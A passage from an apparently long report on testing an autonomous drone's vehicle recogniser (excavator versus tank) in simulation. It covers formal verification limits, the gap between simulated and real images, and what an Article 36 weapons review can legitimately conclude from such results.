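They didn't connect the limits to a recogniser. Gaps of this size would make a proof difficult, because today's tools already struggle with changes of two levels.

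Modelling camera movement also isn't enough for the excavator, because its arm moves separately from its body. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) cuts an image into parts and calculates limits on the pixel values as each part moves in its own way. In one example, two linked arms swing at different angles. This would suit an excavator's arm seen from the side, but the parts are flat cut-outs, so the method can't show the machine from another direction.

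### What five parameters cost

The published proofs concern small images and few parameters.

| Method | Images | What varies | Network checked | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiles | 32 × 32, grey | Camera offset and angle | Two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 neurons | 15 hours on 40 processors |
| Learned decoder | 16 × 16, black and white | Distance and angle to a line | One layer of 64 neurons | 208 hours, with up to five cells at once |
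| Abstract rendering | 48 × 48 to 200 × 200, colour | Camera position or direction | None | Up to 2.3 hours for one range |

An excavator scene needs at least five parameters: the hour, the distance, the direction from which the drone sees the machine, the camera's downward angle and the angle of the arm. If the engineer divides each into 50 steps, the number of cells is

$$50^5=312{,}500{,}000$$

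At the speed of Yang and Rinard's experiment, the same 40 processors would take 203 days to check them all. A defence ministry could do that, and with 1,000 processors it would take eight days. At the speed of Serrano and colleagues' experiment, checking them all would take about 18,600 years. A sixth parameter would multiply each of these times by 50.

Both figures are for networks far smaller than a real recogniser, and 50 steps are too few. With the invented camera from the scene specification, an 8-metre excavator is 267 pixels wide at 300 metres and 247 pixels wide one step further away, at 324 metres. Within that cell, about ten columns of pixels at each end of the machine can show either the excavator or the road. The pixel limits then allow any mixture of the two, perhaps including one that looks like a gun barrel. To keep the width from changing by more than one pixel per cell, the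 engineer would need more than 200 steps for distance alone. Using 200 steps for each parameter would produce 320 billion cells.

A better approach is to start with large cells and split only those that the tool can't decide. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for controllers that steer by camera, using a learned decoder that produces images of, for example, 96 by 96 pixels. If an undecided cell contains both safe and unsafe scenes, the method tries to split it where the two meet. If all its scenes are safe but the limits are too loose to prove it, the method splits the cell along the parameter that most affects the controller's actions. On a task with four parameters, this reduced the undecided share from 21.88% to 8.18% within the same time limit. For the excavator, such a method might split the arm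 angle many times in the dusk scenes but hardly at all at noon.

The engineer can also leave some cells undecided and sample from them. Suppose the tool proves cells that make up 55% of the operational distribution, and 3,000 random scenes from the other 45% produce no failure. The upper bound for all scenes is then $0.45\times0.10\%=0.045\%$, less than half the 0.10% that sampling alone would give.

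### If the renderer is wrong

For the excavator, these methods would prove that the scene specification holds for images from the renderer or from the decoder that replaces it. If those images make dusk too bright, the proof is still valid, but it applies to images the drone's camera will never record. A sampling bound has the same weakness.

Let $c(s)$ be the image that the real camera records of scene $s$. The proof covers $c(s)$ only if every pixel lies within the limits for that scene's cell. The engineer could widen all the limits by $\eta$, and the proof would then cover every real image that differs from the rendered one by at most $\eta$ in each pixel. But with today's tools $\eta$ would have to be tiny, while a shadow that shifts by one pixel can change a pixel's value by 100.

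In slides about Tiler, Yang and Rinard describe a check that detects images the proof doesn't cover. It flags a new image if no tile's stored pixel limits contain it. The check accepted all 1,000 images of the original road. It flagged all 1,000 images with added random noise and all 1,000 images of a road 60 units wide instead of 50. On a drone, such a check could serve the same purpose as the monitor for Audi's steering network, but real cameras also produce noise, so it might flag nearly every frame.

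A learned decoder can be wrong in a way that makes the proof easier. Serrano and colleagues describe their result as correct "modulo the learned decoder", and the decoder only imitates a simulator. If a decoder blurred thin objects, the excavator's level arm might disappear from the images at dusk. The tool could then prove that the recogniser never reports a tank there, because the arm that causes the mistake is missing from the images.

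A bad renderer can also produce spurious counterexamples, but an engineer can check one by recreating the scene, parking a real excavator 900 metres away at dusk with its arm level. A proof covers too many scenes to check them all this way.

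## Checking the simulator against real images

An engineer can check the simulator on a sample of scenes by comparing the recogniser's answers on rendered and real images of each scene. The simulator is good enough for testing if the recogniser fails in the same scenes, and for the same reasons, on rendered images as on real ones. Until somebody has checked this, a failure rate, bound or proof from the simulator applies only to the simulator.

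### Equal failure rates are not enough

Suppose an engineer films 100 real excavator scenes and renders a copy of each in two simulators, A and B (all numbers are invented).

| The recogniser fails on | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Both images | 8 scenes | 0 scenes |
| The rendered image only | 2 | 10 |
| The real image only | 2 | 10 |
| Neither image | 88 | 80 |

The recogniser fails on 10% of the real images and 10% of the images rendered by each simulator. Eight of the ten failures in A also occur on the real images, but none of those in B do. An engineer who relied on B would fix ten errors that occur only in the simulator and miss all ten real ones.

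Failures that occur only in reality are the more dangerous kind, because simulated tests don't reveal them. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, call the result "false confidence". They reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving. Only 61 used more than one of four types of measure: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. They also warn that building a simulator from real-world data doesn't by itself show that simulated and physical tests give the same pass or fail result.

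The recogniser can make the same error on a real image and its rendered counterpart for different reasons, and developers choose fixes based on those reasons. Suppose it reports an excavator at dusk as a tank in both images. In the rendered image, the error comes from the excavator's level arm, which looks like a gun barrel. In the real one, it comes from glare on the cab window, which the renderer doesn't reproduce. Adding rendered excavators with level arms to the training images may fix the simulated failure but not the real one.

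People can't settle either question by looking at the images. They may find a rendered road convincing even though it lacks sensor noise that affects the network, or dismiss a crude rendering that affects the network just as a photograph would. How good a simulator must be also depends on its purpose. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed testing experts at nine companies that work on self-driving vehicles, who said that a simulator can be adequate for testing how a car plans its route but unsuitable for testing how it recognises objects. Recognition depends on light, shadows and sensor effects, which are expensive to reproduce.

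### TNO's comparison of real and simulated roads

In 2024, the Dutch research organisation TNO compared detectors on real and simulated images in a study partly funded by the Dutch defence ministry. *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition*, by Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues, tested a small and a large version of YOLOv8, a widely used detector. The tests used cars, trucks and buses because matching real and simulated images of roads already existed.

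Five of the scenes come from KITTI, a collection of videos recorded from a car driving around Karlsruhe. The Virtual KITTI 2 dataset recreates these videos frame by frame in a game engine. For four more tests, the researchers built a simulation of a road junction in Eindhoven from aerial photographs and public 3D models of the buildings. In each of four conditions, they labelled 60 real frames and rendered 1,000 simulated ones. They placed the simulated vehicles at random along the lanes, so no simulated frame corresponds to a particular real one.

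The paper's "average precision" is the share of detections that are correct, averaged over the vehicle classes and then over the frames, which is a simpler measure than the area under a precision-recall curve. A detected box needs an overlap of only 0.25 with the true box to count as correct.

| Scene | Small detector, real | Small detector, simulated | Large detector, real | Large detector, simulated |
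|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karlsruhe, crowded streets | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Karlsruhe, road and busy junction | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Karlsruhe, mostly stationary camera | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Karlsruhe, forest road | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Karlsruhe, motorway | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Eindhoven, daylight | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Eindhoven, daylight and rain | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
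| Eindhoven, night | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Eindhoven, night and rain | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The scores match most closely on the Karlsruhe road with the busy junction, where the small detector scored 0.36 on real frames and 0.35 on simulated ones, and the large detector scored 0.50 on both. Fokkinga and colleagues applied three statistical tests to each Karlsruhe scene, comparing the average scores, the scores frame by frame, and the distributions of scores. None of the tests found a significant difference for the small detector in the junction scene. Across all five scenes and both detectors, the frame-by-frame test found a difference in eight of ten cases, including the large detector in the junction scene, although its two averages were the same to two decimal places.

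In Eindhoven, every comparison showed a significant difference. The largest was at night, when the small detector scored 0.64 on real images and 0.36 on simulated ones. The detectors often missed simulated trucks or reported them as cars, and they often missed distant cars in the night simulations. Counting only cars narrowed the differences, but most remained significant.

The small detector also had trouble with different conditions in simulation than in reality. On real images, darkness alone hardly affected its score (0.67 to 0.64), but rain at night lowered it to 0.53. On simulated images, darkness alone lowered the score from 0.55 to 0.36, and adding rain made no difference. An engineer with only the simulated results would have collected more dry night images for training, although the real weakness was rain at night. Fokkinga and colleagues describe a similar mismatch in SHIFT, an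 earlier driving dataset, where detectors did best under clear skies in the simulated images but under overcast skies in a real dataset.

The large detector scored higher than the small one in all nine rows, on both real and simulated images. This agreement is weak evidence, because the larger version of a detector usually does better. Still, it suggests that a simulator can help a defence ministry choose between two recognisers even if it can't predict how often either will fail.

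The significance tests treat frames as independent, but neighbouring frames of a video show nearly the same cars, so the tests can make small differences look more certain than they are. The averages also don't show whether the detectors failed on the same frames, which an engineer looking for failures needs to know.

### Differences that come from the labels

Some of the gap between real and simulated scores does not come from the images. In the crowded Karlsruhe scene, the large detector had more false positives on the real frames than on the simulated ones (3,028 against 913), but fewer misses (345 against 1,681).

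Fokkinga and colleagues looked at the frames and found that the labels explained part of this. The people who labelled the real videos had left out many partly hidden cars, so when the detector correctly found one, the scoring counted it as a false positive. The simulator labels every vehicle automatically, including some so well hidden that a person can hardly see them, and the scoring counted a miss whenever the detector didn't report one of these. The researchers had tried to make the two sets of labels more comparable by deleting simulated boxes less than 15 pixels wide or high, but they call that limit arbitrary.

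In one frame of the forest road, at least five cars are visible in the real image but only three in the simulated copy. The labels cover only some of the cars in the real image, so a detector that finds them all would make correct detections that have no matching label. The simulated camera also seems to point slightly higher than the real one.

In the crowded scene, which set of images looks harder depends on the measure. The large detector's average score was higher on the real frames (0.75) than on the simulated ones (0.63). But when all its detections are counted together, only 46% were correct on the real frames, compared with 80% on the simulated ones. The average gives a frame with two cars as much weight as one with twenty, which may partly explain why the two measures give opposite results.

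Missing labels could distort the drone's false alarm rate, which the tests are meant to measure. If a labeller overlooks a tank behind a hedge, a correct tank report counts as a false alarm. The engineer can reduce this problem by applying the same visibility rule to simulated and real images, such as scoring only vehicles that are at least 40 pixels wide and at least half visible. For real footage, somebody has to estimate the visible share by eye or survey the site beforehand.

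### A real car on a test track

A team can also start with the simulator's failures and stage them in reality, instead of collecting footage and copying it. Fremont, Kim and colleagues did this with a real self-driving car at a test site in California, in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). This is the pedestrian study that Seshia summarised. In the simulation, a pedestrian hesitated partway across the road as the car turned right, and in 2% of runs the car broke its safety requirement, which was to keep its centre more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian's.

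From these simulations they chose seven cases to repeat on the track, where a motor pulled a dummy pedestrian across the road.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but similar to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

In one of the five unsafe runs in the first row, the car hit the dummy. Overall, 62.5% of the runs based on simulated failures were unsafe, compared with 6.7% of those based on simulated successes, so the search had clearly found dangerous situations.

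The sample is small, though. The eight runs repeat only two scenes, and even if they were independent, 5 out of 8 would be consistent with a true recurrence rate anywhere from 24% to 91%. Results also varied a lot between runs of the same case. In one case, the closest distance between car and pedestrian ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres on the track, compared with 4.8 metres in the simulator. Some of this variation arose because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out.

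Fremont and colleagues also replayed the track recordings to find out why the car had failed. In the collision, the software had lost track of the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four unsafe runs, it kept switching between giving way and going first. Seshia's summary gives losing track of the pedestrian as the cause, but the recordings showed this in only one of the six unsafe runs. A failure found in simulation may therefore recur on the track for a different reason.

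Fremont and colleagues then simulated four of the track runs again with the timings measured on the track. The simulated cars took paths roughly similar to the real car's, but the differences were large enough that the researchers considered the simulator too inaccurate to support guarantees about the real car. The study also provides little evidence about rendered images, because the car's software detected obstacles with a laser scanner instead of a camera.

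In California, about eight people needed half a day to set up a single scenario and another half day for around 25 runs. The excavator scenes would be simpler to stage, since nothing has to move at exactly the right second, but they would still take people and time. The test should include some scenes that passed in the simulator, because failures that occur only in reality would otherwise go unnoticed.

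### Finding the scene in existing footage

An army with a large archive of labelled footage may already have filmed the scene it needs. In *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*, Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (2021) turn a Scenic program into a search query. An image matches if the program could produce, even if only rarely, the scene described by the image's label. The image may also contain objects that aren't in the program.

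The method checks whether each label matches the program one property at a time. For example, if the program puts one car 4 to 10 metres ahead of another, a logic solver checks whether the labelled positions fit. If they do, the method treats those positions as fixed and moves on to the next property. If a property can't fit, the method tries another pairing of the labelled objects with those in the program. It rejects the image if no pairing works.

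Kim and colleagues used a program to search 700 labelled photographs from Boston for five traffic situations, and asked three people to do the same by hand. The program found every image on which all three people agreed, and some that they had missed, including two taken from a car driving against the traffic. For pedestrians in a junction, the program returned 58 images and the people agreed on 42. Of the 16 extra images, eight were real matches and eight had wrong labels, such as one that placed a pedestrian in the junction who was on the pavement. For a car cutting in from the right, neither the program nor the people found anything. An empty result like this helps the team decide what to film next.

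A later version searches videos, which the drone's rule about 20 consecutive tank reports would require. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) reports that it gave the right answer for 16 of 20 test videos. The errors came from wrong labels, such as a left turn labelled as a right turn. The search slows down quickly as the number of objects grows, because it may have to try every way of matching the objects in the program with those in the video. With eight objects there are 40,320 ways, and the search ran out of time.

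Both studies show how to find real images that correspond to a simulated failure, but neither ran a detector on those images to measure how often the failure recurs.

For the drone, the query would be a program narrowed to the scenes that caused failures in the simulator, which showed an excavator at dusk with its arm roughly level. The archive's labels must include the arm's angle, because the method ignores any property that the labels lack. Without that label, the query would return excavators with their arms at any angle. The engineer might then conclude that the failure was rare in reality, when most of the images didn't show the scene in question.

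Suppose, again with invented figures, that the search returns 12 images and the recogniser reports no tank in any of them. In the simulator, it failed on 85% of such scenes. If the images come from 12 separate occasions, the results rule out a real failure rate of 85%, but the rate could still be as high as 22%, by the same 95% bound that applies to any test without failures. The images might also all come from one training area with pale gravel, where a dark arm is easy to see.

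### Failing for the same reason

In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) tested whether three networks rely on the same parts of a real image and its synthetic counterpart. One network predicts a steering angle, another marks the drivable part of the image, and the third marks the lane lines, so none of them is an object detector.

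For each image, their method looks for a small change to the pixels that shifts the network's output by a set amount. The places where the pixels had to change form a map of the evidence that decided the output. The method averages each map over a grid of 16 by 16 cells and computes the distance between the real and synthetic maps:

$$D=\frac{1}{256}\sum_{p=1}^{256}\left(M^{\text{real}}_p-M^{\text{synthetic}}_p\right)^2$$

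A distance of zero means that the two maps are the same.

Safaei and colleagues tested whether the method can detect a wrong reason by training two copies of the steering network. One learned to read its answer from a small patch planted in a corner of the image, and the other learned to use the road. They then set the patch so that both copies agreed equally well with the original network, which meant that comparing answers alone would not distinguish them. The first copy's map concentrated on the patch, with 3.5 times as much weight there as chance would give. That map was also about twice as far from the original network's map as the second copy's map was.

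The main test used 96 real photographs from KITTI. Ten image generators each produced a synthetic counterpart of every photograph, giving 2,880 comparisons across the three networks. In 426 of them (14.8%), the synthetic image ranked high for matching the photograph in appearance and in the network's output, but the network had used different evidence. About 13.5% would fall into this group by chance if appearance and output were unrelated to the evidence. A good match in appearance and output was therefore almost no help in predicting whether the network had used the same evidence.

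The 14.8% may mean less than it seems to, because "high" means high compared with the other images in the test, many of which were poor. Three of the ten generators produced images that the researchers regard as failures. When they repeated part of the analysis with another way of mapping the evidence, the two methods agreed well for the drivable area but hardly at all for steering and lane lines. Safaei and colleagues recommend using the maps to pick out suspicious cases for a person to inspect, and say a small distance doesn't show that a system is safe.

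If a real excavator is on site, a simpler way to test the reason for the mistake is to make the same change in the simulator and in reality. In the simulated dusk scene, raising the excavator's arm to 40 degrees lowered the recogniser's confidence that it was a tank from 0.83 to 0.21. The operator can raise the real excavator's arm while the drone films. If confidence on the real images falls from 0.79 to 0.25, the arm's position affects the recogniser both in the simulator and in reality. If it only falls to 0.76, the recogniser is making the same mistake in reality for a different reason, and training on more rendered images of arms probably won't help.

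### Military vehicles, thermal images and radar

Military researchers have mostly asked whether synthetic images help train a recogniser. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review from TNO and the Swedish Defence Research Agency, describes several studies in which they did. In one, adding many simulated military vehicles to a small set of real photographs improved a detector, and more variety in the simulated images improved it further. In another, image generators trained on only a handful of real examples produced training pictures that helped a detector find military vehicles. A third study improved vehicle detection in drone images by inserting generated vehicles of the rarer types into existing pictures.

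These results don't show that simulated images are suitable for testing. Training images only have to teach the network something that helps with real images, but in a test, the network's result on a simulated scene has to predict its result on the real one. Suppose developers train a network on crude renderings in random colours, and it learns to ignore colour and rely on shape. It might then classify 95% of real vehicles correctly but only 70% of the crude ones (invented figures), so the renderings would be misleading as a test even though they were good for training.

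A network trained and tested in the same simulator can learn peculiarities of the renderer, such as edges that are always sharp, and then do better on the test than it would on real images. This may explain part of the improvement in the retrained versions of TaxiNet and in the car detector trained on Grand Theft Auto V images.

Thermal images add a difficulty because the camera records heat, so the simulator has to calculate how warm each part of a vehicle is. An excavator that has been digging for an hour has a hot engine and warm hydraulics, while one that has stood overnight may be as cold as the ground. The scene parameters therefore have to include the weather and what the machine was doing earlier. The 2024 work that applied explainable AI to infrared images of vehicles was also about training.

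Hofmeijer and colleagues warn that models that connect pictures with words were trained mainly on colour images and may not suit thermal ones. An engineer who used such a model to judge whether simulated thermal images resemble real ones could get a misleading answer.

In a radar image, a vehicle appears as a pattern of bright points where metal surfaces and corners send the signal back. The pattern can change when the turret turns or a hatch opens. Radar simulators calculate the pattern from a 3D model of the vehicle, so a missing fuel drum or a wrong surface in the model can add or remove a bright point. Researchers often train radar recognisers on simulated images and test them on measured ones. The US Air Force Research Laboratory released the SAMPLE collection for this purpose, pairing measured radar images of military vehicles with simulated counterparts. High accuracy on the measured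 images shows that the simulated ones were good enough for training. To find out whether they are also good enough for testing, researchers would have to run one fixed recogniser on both images in each pair and count how often it fails on both.

The drone's tests should also include scenes without vehicles. In the older tests that Ratches described, the errors with simulated imagery were mainly in false alarms, and a comparison using only pictures of tanks would have missed them.

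### The validation circle

All these comparisons need real images with reliable labels, but engineers turned to simulation because they had too few, particularly of rare vehicles and bad weather. If they had enough real images to validate the simulator in every condition, they could test the recogniser on those images directly and would need the simulator less.

Fokkinga and colleagues describe this problem and looked for patterns that would let them compare real and simulated images without labels. For instance, a detector is usually less confident about distant vehicles, which appear higher in the picture. They plotted confidence against the vertical position of each reported box, fitted one curve to the real images and another to the simulated ones, and compared the two. In most cases the curves differed significantly. Many of them also fitted the data badly. For the simulated Eindhoven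 images in daylight, the curve explained only 4% of the variation in the large detector's confidence.

Such a comparison can reveal that a simulator is wrong, but a match wouldn't validate it, because a recogniser could be equally confident about excavators at 900 metres in both sets of images and be correct in only one. Fokkinga and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet found a way to validate simulated test data without real data. The experts Song and colleagues interviewed also had no established method for deciding when simulated scenes are realistic enough.

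Validating a simulator where real images are plentiful does not show that it can be trusted elsewhere. In the Eindhoven results, the large detector scored 0.79 on real daylight images and 0.73 on simulated ones, a gap many engineers would accept. At night, with the same junction and the same simulator, it scored 0.76 on real images and 0.56 on simulated ones.

### Partial ways out

The simulator is easier to check against real images for excavators than for tanks. A defence ministry can hire excavators and film them at dusk, in rain and under tarpaulins. Such scenes, with no tanks in them, are all that is needed to check the simulator for the specification against false tank reports. Checking it for the specification against missed tanks requires real tanks, and an army may have few or none of the types it expects to face.

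Another way is to simulate only part of the image. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) compared real, simulated and mixed runs of a small vehicle on indoor tracks with obstacles. In the mixed runs, a real vehicle drove on a real track while software inserted rendered objects into its sensor data.

| Test | Failures in reality | Failures in simulation | Failures in mixed runs |
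|---|---|---|---|
| Depth sensor, difficult obstacles | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, difficult obstacles | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The pure simulation was wrong in both directions, and the mixed runs matched reality each time. When Lambertenghi and colleagues also gave the driving software the true positions of the obstacles in the first test, the real failures disappeared, so errors in detecting the obstacles had caused them.

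These results come from a few runs with a toy-sized vehicle, but the idea suits the drone. An engineer could insert a rendered excavator into real footage of a road at dusk, so the background and camera noise would be real. This would help most with false alarms caused by the background. It would help less with the level arm, because the renderer would still produce the arm and the light on it.

Alternatively, the engineer can use the simulator only to suggest what to test with real images. If a simulated failure recurs in real images of an excavator, the recogniser has a real fault, however poor the simulator is. Fokkinga and colleagues likewise suggest using simulation to find difficult conditions and then collecting real images of them. But their night results show that a simulator can identify the wrong conditions, and this method does not measure how often the recogniser fails.

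To estimate a rate, the engineer can correct the simulated result with a small number of real scenes. Suppose the recogniser fails on a share $p_{\text{sim}}$ of a very large number of rendered scenes. The engineer also has $n$ pairs of real and rendered images. In $b$ of the pairs, the recogniser fails only on the rendered image, and in $c$ of them only on the real one. If the pairs are a random sample of the same kinds of scene, an estimate of the real failure rate is

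$$\hat p_{\text{real}}=p_{\text{sim}}+\frac{c-b}{n}$$

When $b$ and $c$ are about equal, the standard error of this estimate is roughly $\sqrt{b+c}/n$. For simulators A and B, with 100 pairs each, it works out as follows:

| Method | Estimated real failure rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 real images alone | 10% | 3.0 percentage points |
| With simulator A | 10% | 2.0 points |
| With simulator B | 10% | 4.5 points |

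Simulator A makes the estimate more precise because the recogniser mostly fails in the same scenes in simulation as in reality. Simulator B makes the estimate less precise, so the engineer would do better to use only the 100 real images.

Even the result with simulator A is far too imprecise to show that a recogniser fails less than once in a thousand scenes. That would take thousands of pairs, including enough from dusk, rain and every other condition that matters. For a new enemy tank that nobody has filmed from above, there are no pairs. The engineer then has to assume that the simulator is about as accurate for that tank as for the vehicles it has been compared with, and cannot test this assumption until somebody films one.

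## What a weapons review can conclude from the results

Test results often reach the official who conducts the weapons review shortened to a phrase such as "verified in simulation". The reviewer has to work out what the phrase covers and whether that is enough for the decision the law requires.

### The duty to review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary, this determination covers the use the state expects, not every possible misuse. A reviewer can therefore approve the drone for open country in daylight and refuse it for a road with civilian traffic. The reviewer also has to consider whether an attacker can direct the weapon at a specific military objective, as Article 51 requires. If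 the drone often confuses excavators with tanks, that counts against it on this point, but the treaty doesn't set an acceptable error rate or prescribe any tests.

The United States is not a party, but its defence department has required legal reviews of new weapons since 1974. Its policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, according to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. Under the January 2023 version, testers must show that a system works as intended in realistic conditions and against an enemy who adapts. The system must also complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator. Changes to the software require new tests, so retraining the recogniser on dusk scenes would require them too.

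A drone that selects its own targets generally also needs approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. A drone whose operator selects each target needs the testing but not this approval. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the approval when the military need is urgent, and a legislative provision in AGORA would require notice of such waivers. The directive doesn't specify how many scenes to test or how many failures to accept.

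These rules may be changing. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Its aim, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing. The update was due by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, so a reviewer should check whether the 2023 requirements still apply.

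US law also limits what simulation can replace. For major weapons programmes, it defines operational testing as field testing under realistic combat conditions, and an assessment based only on simulation doesn't count. Simulation can still supply part of the evidence, but defence department rules require an official to accredit the simulator for that purpose first. Accreditation for testing flight control, for example, wouldn't cover testing the recogniser. In May 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office that oversees operational testing to 46 people, about half its previous size.

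The United Kingdom is a party to the protocol. Its defence ministry said in 2016 that military lawyers conduct the reviews and give advice at several stages of a purchase. Early advice would help with the drone because a lawyer who sees the scenario program before the tests can still ask for snow or tarpaulins to be included.

### The links between the law and the image

A claim about the drone's lawful use rests on five links, each with its own evidence.

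| Link | Evidence for it | Who vouches for it | How its failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal category to visual class | Legal analysis, and intelligence about how people use the object | Legal adviser and commander | The drone names the object correctly, but attacking it is unlawful |
| Visual class to scene parameters | A comparison of the simulator's models and ranges with vehicles in the region | Vehicle experts and test engineers | A real excavator turns up that no scene could contain |
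| Scene parameters to rendered images | Checks that each parameter changes the picture correctly | Simulator developers | The log records heavy rain, but the picture shows a dry road |
| Rendered images to real ones | Paired real and rendered scenes | A trials team independent of the contractor | The recogniser fails on a real scene and passes its rendered copy |
| Test conditions to place of use | Flight logs, weather records and traffic surveys | The unit that will fly the drone | False alarms are more common than predicted, or occur in unexpected scenes |

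"Verified in simulation" describes a result on the rendered images. The result may be excellent, but testing in the simulator can't show that its library lacks an excavator or that the excavator on the road belongs to a farmer.

The reviewer also can't multiply five probabilities to get an overall figure. Engineers can estimate a failure rate from paired images, but nobody can calculate the probability that the scenario program's author forgot something important. The reviewer can ask someone outside the contractor's team to look for omissions, and should record who did so.

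### Two statements about the excavator

Suppose a reviewer has the following invented evidence. The legal adviser accepts that tanks are military by nature. The simulator's twelve excavator models cover most machines in the region, but a survey finds five others in use. Engineers have checked that every parameter affects the image. The earlier test found four failures in 3,000 simulated scenes, which corresponds to a failure rate of about 2% on the unit's expected flights. A trials team filmed 300 separate scenes with three hired excavators at one dry training area, and the recogniser reported a tank in two of the scenes.

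A contractor's brochure might summarise this as follows:

> We verified in simulation that the system distinguishes military from civilian vehicles with 99.9% accuracy.

The strongest statement that the evidence permits is longer:

In simulated scenes of twelve excavator models, weighted to match the unit's expected flights, the recogniser reports an excavator as a tank about 2% of the time, with a 95% upper confidence bound of about 5%. All the simulated errors occurred when the sun was low and the excavator was heavily obscured. The recogniser made the same error in two of 300 scenes filmed at one dry training area. Nobody has tested it on covered excavators or on five other models used in the region, or in snow or at night. A tank report is evidence of the vehicle's type, but it does not establish that an attack is lawful.

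The brochure's 99.9% is the share of excavator scenes in which the system did not report a tank. This figure is an estimate from a sample, so the word "verified" wrongly suggests a proof. It also applies to the mix of scenes in the test, not the mix the unit will encounter. The phrase "military from civilian" describes a legal distinction, but the test only covered types of machine.

The reviewer should next ask how often a tank report will be wrong, which neither statement answers. That depends on how many tanks and excavators the drone films. Suppose it films 10 tanks and 2,000 excavators over a season and correctly reports nine of the tanks. If it also reports 0.3% of the excavators as tanks, there are six false reports, and 40% of all tank reports are wrong. If it reports 2% of them as tanks, there are 40 false reports, and 82% of all tank reports are wrong. An operator who has read "99.9%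 accuracy" would probably trust the tank reports far too much.

On this evidence, a reviewer might approve the recogniser for alerting an operator to vehicles, provided the operator has another way to identify them. It would be hard to defend letting the drone attack vehicles on that road without such a check.

### A claim about civilians

Suppose another contractor claims that its recogniser "identifies civilians with 98% accuracy in simulation". To test the recogniser, the engineers needed a scene parameter for civilian status, so they gave the simulated fighters rifles and dark clothes, gave the civilians bright clothes and empty hands, and labelled each figure accordingly.

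A weapons review can't conclude from the 98% result that the recogniser can tell civilians from fighters, because a person's legal status can depend on facts that an image doesn't show. The engineers replaced the legal category with clothes and rifles, so the result measures only how well the recogniser finds those. It would label a shepherd with a rifle a fighter and an unarmed soldier in a bright shirt a civilian. Better rendering, or tests on real photographs of actors in the same costumes, wouldn't fix these errors.

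The strongest conclusion might be that, in rendered daylight scenes at up to 200 metres, the recogniser reports a rifle for 94% of the people who visibly carry one and 2% of those who don't (invented numbers). This may be useful to an operator, but the reviewer can't treat it as a test of distinction.

A more cautious use of the recogniser could avoid the legal category by having the drone withhold an attack whenever it detects any person near the target. "Person" is much closer to a visual class, so engineers can test this rule through the remaining links. The rule would protect a visible farmer and a visible soldier trying to surrender, but not people inside a building or a vehicle's cab. An enemy could also defeat it by standing beside the tank.

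### Can testing ever be enough?

Some lawyers and officials would rely on testing if the weapon's use is narrowly limited. The standard example is Schmitt's remote desert. Limiting the target to tanks strengthens the first link, and limiting the place and time makes it easier to match the test conditions to the conditions of use. The reviewer can also make these limits conditions of approval, which is more useful than a simple yes or no.

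An obvious limit is to forbid using the drone when the sun is low, since all four simulated errors occurred then. The engineer would have to test the restricted drone on new scenes, because the limit is based on failures in the earlier ones.

The wording of such a limit matters. If the simulator modelled an April day with sunset at about 19:45, a rule against flying after 18:00 would exclude its dusk scenes. In December, sunset at the same place might be at about 16:00, and the drone could fly through all of dusk without breaking the rule. A limit on the sun's height would work all year, and the drone can calculate that height from its clock and position. A limit such as "only when the vehicle is at least half visible" is harder to enforce, because the drone would need to identify the vehicle to estimate how much of it is hidden.

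The ICRC wants binding restrictions on autonomous weapons. In 2021, it proposed banning those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and banning the use of any autonomous weapon against people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, limiting how long, where and on what scale the weapons operate, keeping them away from civilians, and requiring human supervision with the ability to intervene.

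An autonomous drone that attacks tanks would satisfy the limit on targets, but using it on the mixed road would break the limit on civilians. The proposed ban on attacking people fits the evidence about recognition well, because claims about people fail at the first link. The ban on unpredictable weapons is harder to apply, because the proposal doesn't define how predictable a weapon must be. The reviewer could predict that the error rate will be at most 5%, but not which excavator the drone will mistake for a tank.

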